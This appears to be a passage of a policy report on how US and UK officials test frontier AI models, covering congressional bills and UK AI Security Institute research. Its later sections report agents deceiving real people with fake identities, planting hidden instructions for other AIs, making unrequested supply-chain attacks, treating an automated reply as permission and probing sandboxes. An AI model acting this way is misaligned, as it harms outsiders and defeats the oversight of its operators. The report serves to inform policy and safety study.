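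The later practices cover what to do once an agent misbehaves. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, operators should have shutdown policies, preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and confirm that the monitors and containment work before restarting. They should start or resume a training run or evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies ask companies to share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. All of this is voluntary, apart from any reporting duties companies already have under other laws.

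The agencies recommend tests of containment. They say operators should have people and AI systems attack the controls and monitors to find weaknesses, and have independent evaluators assess both. The agencies do not propose that CAISSI measure how often a model leaves its task, and they set no level of misbehaviour that should delay a release. But if companies reported their incidents, officials would learn about rare behaviour in real work that a few hundred test runs could easily miss.

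The guidance is also relevant to government testers' own work. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which are the kind of systems developers give CAISI. In the UK, one of the clearest control incidents of the year began in a government laboratory.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article of 3 December by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the agencies wrote for the wrong readers. Four laboratories had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents since July, about half of which had reached an outside party. The advice did not address these victims, because they were not training or evaluating agents. The article also criticises the exclusion of hijacked agents. Mitiga has a commercial interest in customers worrying about rogue agents, but the point about victims is sound.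 The exclusion is easier to defend, because a company needs different remedies for an agent that follows a criminal's instructions and one that takes unauthorised action unprompted.

NIST has continued this work. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November that covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, as well as attacks on AI systems. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency now plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part for misuse and malfunction. NIST's writing on incidents thus covers uninstructed behaviour, but CAISSI's evaluations still focus on the kinds of examples Lutnick listed in 2025.

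### CAISSI's money, leadership and reports

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The novice laboratory trial described earlier cost $1.9 million, so running two a year, as METR's post suggested for the field, would take nearly two-fifths of the center's annual budget. Testing for rare misbehaviour is also expensive, because it needs many varied scenarios and people to review the results.

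The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April a new director lost the job within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was acting as director, and other staff had left. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluation reports. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and the Associated Press reported in November that the center had still not resumed. This makes it much harder for outsiders to find out whether its tests reach beyond misuse. The 2024 report on o1 listed the domains staff had examined, so a reader could see that deception was not among them. CAISSI could now be testing for deception, or could have dropped its work on autonomy, without the public knowing.

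Even with more money, its staff would be working with unfinished methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. In his example, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight correctly will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. On 4 October, Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead it and report to the president and his chief of staff. Critics fear that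 officials could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

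## What would the bills before Congress make developers submit to?

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills on testing AI models, but none had passed. The American AI Security Act would make developers show their most capable models to the NSA before release, so that officials could check for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act explicitly covers loss of control and deception, but it would still let developers release models that did badly in testing. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even models used only in-house.

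### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for deploying it. The developer would have to do this before the model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The bill would end the choice developers have under Executive Order 14409 to decline to provide early access.

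The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have "full access" and could extend the review once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Even 60 days is only slightly longer than the eight weeks of laboratory sessions in the trial with novices, which also took months to prepare. The NSA would therefore have to rely mostly on automated tests and red-teaming.

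A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. This comes much closer to a power to block a release than anything in the executive order, because the NSA could recommend a fix that takes months. But the developer could deploy the model if the government did not finish the review in time, so a slow or understaffed agency would lose its power to delay the release.

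The workload could be heavy. If six companies each submitted four new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have 24 reviews to do. At 30 days each, about two would be under way on average (24 × 30 ÷ 365), or about four if the NSA used every extension. Each review might need hacking specialists, biologists and chemists with security clearances, and several companies could submit models in the same month.

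Neither account of the bill mentions deception, controllability or uninstructed behaviour among the subjects of the review. The sponsors knew about the problem, because on 9 September they had introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which is meant to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents in their own networks, as Gottheimer's office announced in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). They thus treated rogue agents as a problem for the organisations whose networks the agents enter, and misuse as one for the government to examine before release.

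### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a much broader view of the hazards in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. The program would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold Biden used in 2023. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

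The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
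- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope they intended
- pursues goals different from those they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

"Scheming behavior" is a separate kind of incident. Hawley and Blumenthal define it as behaviour by a system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test would fit this definition.

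The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident would count as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents went beyond the scope their operators intended. Mythos 5's fake identities would probably not count as scheming, because they deceived the maintainer of a public software project rather than the model's designer or operator.

The first items on the list are so broad that they cover trivial failures. A chatbot that writes 600 words when told to write 500 has behaved contrary to its instructions. If a model ignores an instruction once in 10,000 tasks and people give it a million tasks a day, it produces 100 loss-of-control scenarios a day by this definition. Officials would have to grade incidents by severity for the data to be of much use, and the bill contains no severity scale.

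Despite the loose wording, the program would test a model's propensity to subvert its overseers, which American testers have mostly not been told to measure. Biden's 2024 memorandum called only for testing whether a model was capable of carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously. To estimate how likely subversion is, officials would need many realistic runs, because a hacking score measures only capability.

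Developers would have to take part in testing and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data, weights, and details of its training and design. That is more than the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing center can demand today. The duty would begin early, since anyone who takes steps to start a training run would count as a developer. A company that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

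A bad test result has much weaker consequences than failing to take part. A developer may deploy a model only if it is complying with the duty to take part, but the model does not have to pass. The program would send the developer a formal report identifying the risks and would develop recommendations for containing them. The text does not make those recommendations binding, or clearly require the tests to be complete before release. A company could cooperate, receive a report that its model schemes against its operators, and release the model the next day.

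The ban also applies only to release outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using the model internally as long as it still cooperated with the program.

Hawley and Blumenthal intended the program to supply evidence for a stronger law. The secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight based on the test results, including standards, certification and licensing. That plan would have to address self-replication, scheming and automated AI development. The program would also propose options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

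An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, went further in restricting release but appears to have covered a narrower range of risks. According to AGORA's entry on the bill, it would have set up an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited companies from deploying risky ones. It lapsed without becoming law.

### The draft that would put CAISI into law

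CAISI had no statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick was able to rename it and change its priorities with a press statement. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would give the center a legal basis for three years. It would also authorise $100 million a year over that period, ten times what the center now receives.

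The draft directs the center to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and to "measure and mitigate national security risks". It does not limit the evaluations to particular hazards, so officials could test for deception. The center is also meant to keep the country's lead in interpretability, which the draft defines to include how well people can find the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior".

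Under Obernolte and Trahan's bill, developers would still choose whether to share models with the center, and its standards would remain voluntary. The center would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer gave it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity the information concerns.

A company might share more if it knew officials could not use the results against it, and a center that depends on companies' goodwill has reason to offer that assurance. But if a test showed that a model had evaded its operators, officials could not act until they had established the same fact some other way.

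The draft pairs these voluntary tests with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the center would license to audit developers. The center could refer problems found in the audits to the attorney general. But the restriction on using information covers any organization with a proven ability to "develop or evaluate" advanced AI, so it might also apply to the auditors' reports, though the drafters presumably did not intend that.

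### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no section on CAISI. It would make an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, responsible for licensing IVOs.

The bill concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

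- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by "evading control" of its developer or user

The bill names loss of control directly, and its item on unsupervised crimes covers much of what a rogue agent might do. But the threshold is high. If agents carried out 1,000 unrequested attacks that each did $5 million of damage, no single incident would reach $1 billion, even though the total would be $5 billion. A small attack could still count as evidence that a larger one was foreseeable.

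The strictest duties fall on "very large" developers, those that in the preceding three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an IVO to continually assess whether its safety policies, monitoring and fixes reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would also assess models the company used only internally.

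This access could be better for testing for deception than a month with a finished model, since METR thinks such tests need deep access to the developer's systems. But an IVO assesses how a company manages risk, and the bill doesn't require it to run its own tests on each model. Organizations applying to become IVOs would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find them adequate. Because the methods could differ, two IVOs could judge similar models differently.

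They would judge mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of damage has an expected loss of $20 million, which the benefits of a popular commercial model could easily exceed. An IVO would also need the probability that the model evades control, which no existing test can estimate with much confidence.

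The developer pays the IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to please it. To counter this, IVOs would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also makes a licensed IVO immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence, but could not be sued for damages over a catastrophe.

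After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on the plan, and the under secretary receives both the report and the opinion. A developer that fails to respond faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the recommended corrections, but the under secretary's regulations could.

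Developers would also have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Such incidents include loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The bill excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. This spares companies from reporting every test that elicits deception, but it also exempts the most likely early evidence of a deceptive model.

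### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that concluded a model posed such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the application. A developer that applied on the last day might wait until day 40 for a ruling, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making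 a new finding.

A company that disobeyed the order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order, but filing a lawsuit would not suspend it.

Obernolte and Trahan would also bar any official, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department probably could not have used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on that ground. It might still have used them by citing a less serious concern, because the clause covers only actions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophe.

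Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the department could order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Companies would also have to build ways to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. That requirement concerns controllability, though a working switch would be of limited use if nobody noticed the misbehaviour in time.

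### Other proposals

Senators have been negotiating over a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty does not by itself assign anyone to test models. A court or regulator would judge, often after harm had happened, whether the developer had tested its model carefully enough.

AI companies have written proposals too. Anthropic's draft bill lists three risks, including a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which Khan criticised, includes duties on loss of control. Both companies therefore support addressing loss of control in federal law, although they would be among the first to bear the cost of complying.

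The four most detailed congressional proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who tests | Compulsory? | Hazards named | Stage | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, for covered models | Cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Before release or a substantially modified deployment | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations, unless the review overruns |
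| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, jobs | Duty starts with training; ban applies to release | Report and recommendations; release still allowed |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI, with private auditors | CAISI's tests are voluntary | No fixed list for CAISI; weapons, unsupervised crimes and evading control for developers | No fixed stage for CAISI's tests | Officials may not use what developers share with CAISI to regulate them |
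| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, for very large developers | Weapons, unsupervised crimes, evading control | Continuing, including internal use | Developer must respond; Commerce may suspend the model if catastrophe is imminent |

### The dispute over compulsory testing

Gottheimer argues that officials need to examine powerful models before people use them, and that a voluntary system can't guarantee this. In November he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. That objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers, at least for weapons and cyber tests that depend on secret information. It is weaker for tests of deception, where access to the model and its training records probably matters more than access to classified material.

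Competition is another argument for making review compulsory. If two companies finish similar models in the same week and only one submits to a 30-day review, the other has the market to itself for a month, which gives even a company that wants to cooperate a reason not to. A compulsory review would delay both equally.

Some in the industry accept part of this case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress in 2025 to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He did not endorse the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. After its models were suspended in 2026, Anthropic went further and supported a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for authority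 to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The Trump administration objects that compulsory review would slow American companies and help China. Trump gave the same reason for calling off an early version of his order. Gottheimer replies that his bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation" and that testing is part of winning the race "the right way".

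Delay is a legitimate concern, but the proposals differ greatly in how much of it they would impose. The NSA's review could hold up a model for 60 days, plus the time needed for fixes. The Hawley and Blumenthal program sets no waiting period. The FRONTIER Act would delay a release only if the secretary issued an emergency order. Opponents have a stronger point about foreign developers, because American officials could do little to a Chinese company that posted an untested model's weights online.

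Another objection is that the government is not ready, because the Commerce Department's center lacks money and settled leadership and the methods for measuring loss of control are immature. None of the four proposals in the table sets a pass mark that a company could dispute. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill avoids the problem by requiring only that developers participate in testing, so officials can learn how to test before Congress decides what a failure should mean. But until then, a bad test result would not trigger any protection for the public.

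The present system also involves some compulsion. In June the Commerce Department took two models off the market without a hearing or a published finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company in that position would normally get notice, could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could take a final order to court. A developer worried about arbitrary decisions might reasonably prefer that process to a voluntary framework backed by export controls.

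### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. WTFVote's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action on the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, except for the part its sponsors introduced as the FRONTIER Act. All unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

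Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is rewriting the bill and that the other, Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. They would expand incident reporting, subject companies to audits, and require them to disclose information about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

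Trahan's other main change would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, argued that 50 different sets of rules would make America fall behind China. The presidents of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that states must be free to protect people while Congress stalls (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

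Democrats won both chambers in November, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. A bill to make testing compulsory would still need Republican votes, because Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats.

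## Does the UK AI Security Institute test for more than misuse?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests for more than misuse. It has checked whether unreleased models would sabotage research or attack outsiders without being told to, and it publishes many of its results. But it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot stop a release.

### The institute's remit

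The UK AI Security Institute was already looking beyond misuse when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 it reported testing leading models for "cyber, chemical, biological, and agent capabilities" and checking how well their safeguards worked. That August it planned research on safety cases "focusing on risks from loss of control and autonomy", according to its own list of its work.

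In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". A month later, staff were still looking beyond misuse and published their approach to "technical solutions for misuse and loss of control". Some later projects do focus on criminals and hostile states, as the new name might suggest, including studies of fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

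In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said its role was to "evaluate and understand the capabilities of frontier AI models" and to identify potential risks before they reach the public. This description names no hazards, so staff have more freedom than Lutnick's list gives the American center. But the institute is a research organisation inside a government department, so a minister could probably narrow its role without asking Parliament.

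### Research on autonomy, control and alignment

Cyber and biological work still takes up much of the programme. In October 2026, for example, staff found that filtering the training data of openly available biology models made them safer, but that further training might undo this.

Other teams study what models might do by themselves. Besides the self-replication tests, the institute has built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the isolated computers they are tested in. In April 2026, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their own research platform. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. An agent that can learn this much from inside a sandbox will often be able to tell that it is being tested.

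The institute also works on *AI control*, the study of how to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to get around its operators. Staff have tested monitoring systems that look for sabotage by coding agents, and in July 2026 they described attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to find weaknesses. These tests cover a company's defences against its own models rather than the refusals and filters that guard against misuse by customers.

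The institute's alignment work includes the sabotage tests it ran on the early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute also pays outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which announced grants to 60 projects in February 2026. New partners brought the Alignment Project's total funding to £27 million.

A minority of this research tests models before release. Much of the rest produces tools or examines models that people can already use. The clearest published cases of staff looking for uninstructed behaviour in an unreleased model are the tests of Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

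### Money and access

The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that the British institute's budget is around $80 million a year. Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

The institute gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). British law gives it no say over the models' release.

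### The cyber test of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, staff ran a hacking challenge to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. They tested seven models over 122 runs. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the network. Staff gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

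| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to pressure the maintainer for approval, and it sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It also left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

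One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. General monitoring triggered the alert, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. Staff ended the runs, then worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there.

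The institute found no real-world harm but acknowledged that the agents had only narrowly failed in several cases. In one, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment, but someone less careful might have run it normally.

Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the institute called this the first time it had seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person in the real world. In the 2023 simulation of a trading company, an agent had also lied without being told to, but only to a fictional manager.

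Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, held the testers responsible, saying the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Anthropic pointed out that the prompts placed no specific restrictions on how the agents could use the internet.

### Why a test for misuse found deception

To find out what a criminal could do with a model, testers give it a difficult goal, useful tools, plenty of time and no filters. Those conditions also give an agent the means and a reason to go beyond its task. A model taking a written biology test has no such opportunity because it can only answer questions.

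According to the institute, the Mythos 5 agent deceived people because deception looked like a way to complete the task. It kept searching for ways to reach the protected data, and some of the ways it found involved real people. The faulty prompt in some runs may have made this more likely. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not been clear that earlier models needed such instructions.

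The test's score showed only whether each agent had retrieved the data, so it would not have revealed the fake identities. Staff found them because traffic through Tor set off an alert, which led them to read the records of every run. An agent that did the same things through an ordinary connection might have escaped notice, so the institute began checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

### What the July test cannot show about released products

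The table does not show that Mythos 5 attacks strangers in a fifth of its tasks. The nine runs came from one kind of challenge, in which the prompt was sometimes faulty. The runs were also not independent, since some agents used accounts that others had left behind. Even if they had been independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent.

The lack of bad events in the other five models doesn't prove much either. By the 3/*n* rule, 44 runs without a bad event can't rule out a rate of about 7 percent, and even higher rates remain possible for each model because the runs were spread over all five.

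Anthropic had by then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. That is a far lower rate than 10 in 122, but the Anthropic models could reach the internet only because of a misconfiguration. Neither figure can therefore be used to predict how often an agent would attack outsiders while doing ordinary work.

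The institute tested versions that were not on sale. A released model would normally have classifiers designed to block such activity, though blocking an action doesn't remove the model's tendency to attempt it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. However, the company also found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident.

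Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July test from one point in the agent's record, using several models. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for the three other models. All of the models faced a similar situation, so the difference probably came mainly from the models rather than the set-up. The 83 percent applies only to an agent that has already reached that point, which most runs might never do.

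The institute has since tightened its tests. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

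These changes protect the public, but they also make misuse tests less likely to reveal this kind of behaviour by accident. A well-contained agent has fewer chances to misbehave, so staff need a test designed to find out whether it would.

### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra for more than misuse before OpenAI released it to the public. Staff asked Astra only to complete a hacking challenge, with its cyber classifiers off, and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the challenge. They used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, including the internet and the people the agent might contact. No real system or person was involved, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

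Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute's figures, 32 percent for Astra and 7 percent for Sol, are slightly higher because they include failed attempts to deliver malicious code. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

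Staff then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. These runs had explicit limits, so the institute's critics can't object, as they could in July, that nobody had told the agents where to stop.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. Asking is an improvement if someone is there to refuse, but it would give little protection to a company that leaves agents running overnight with a similar automatic reply.

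Astra may have detected signs that it was in a simulation, so the institute concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing in the real world. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, and that containment and monitoring may also be necessary.

The tests of Astra had no pass mark, and the institute published its findings on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model. The public could therefore learn about the risk from a government body, but too late to influence the launch.

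The staff built the Astra test around a failure they already knew about. They acknowledged that a full assessment would also have to find kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model had shown, and called this an urgent and open technical question. The July test found something new because the agents were free to do things nobody had planned for. Testers now have to give agents enough freedom in a simulation to behave unexpectedly, without letting them reach real people.

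### What the latest cyber test measured

The hardest cyber test so far at the institute shows how much the institute also learns about autonomy from misuse testing. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Staff had planted no route for an attacker, so a model had to find its own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models, which staff tested with safeguards disabled.

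Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on the institute's cyber range, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and staff had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. A fault in the network also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results therefore do not show that either model could break into any well-run company.

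The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results are evidence of autonomy rather than uplift. In separate British tests, GPT-6 Astra has shown considerable hacking ability and a tendency to attack outsiders without being asked.

### The American request to test first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge first reported the request in Politico on 24 September, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, both unnamed (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). They attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI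 Security Institute tests*). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

The American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in government networks. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

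Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and said that only certain American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

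Even a short wait could matter, because the institute often receives models shortly before their release. If American officials took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the company launched soon afterwards, British staff might have only a few days to test the model, or might not see it until its release. They would have to drop slower work such as simulations with many varied scenarios.

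The order of testing also affects what the public learns. The American center has stopped publishing its evaluations, while the British institute has published results on deception and on attacks that models made without being asked. If the institute loses early access, the public will lose its best government source on what unreleased models do without being told to.

The British government played down the effect, saying that the institute continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. The December report on GPT-6.2 Astra partly supports this, since staff ran the model with its safeguards disabled. The institute also does not need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 it found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute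 could therefore keep studying dangerous abilities without the American companies' help, but it would be some months behind and would learn little about how their newest models tend to behave.

### The prospects for a British law

Britain has no law that requires testing before release. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models, though the AI minister has not ruled one out.

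On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned about AI's danger to human rights, a much broader subject than the testing of frontier models. A bill that followed its advice could regulate how employers or the police use AI without giving the institute any new access. The government does not have to introduce such a bill.

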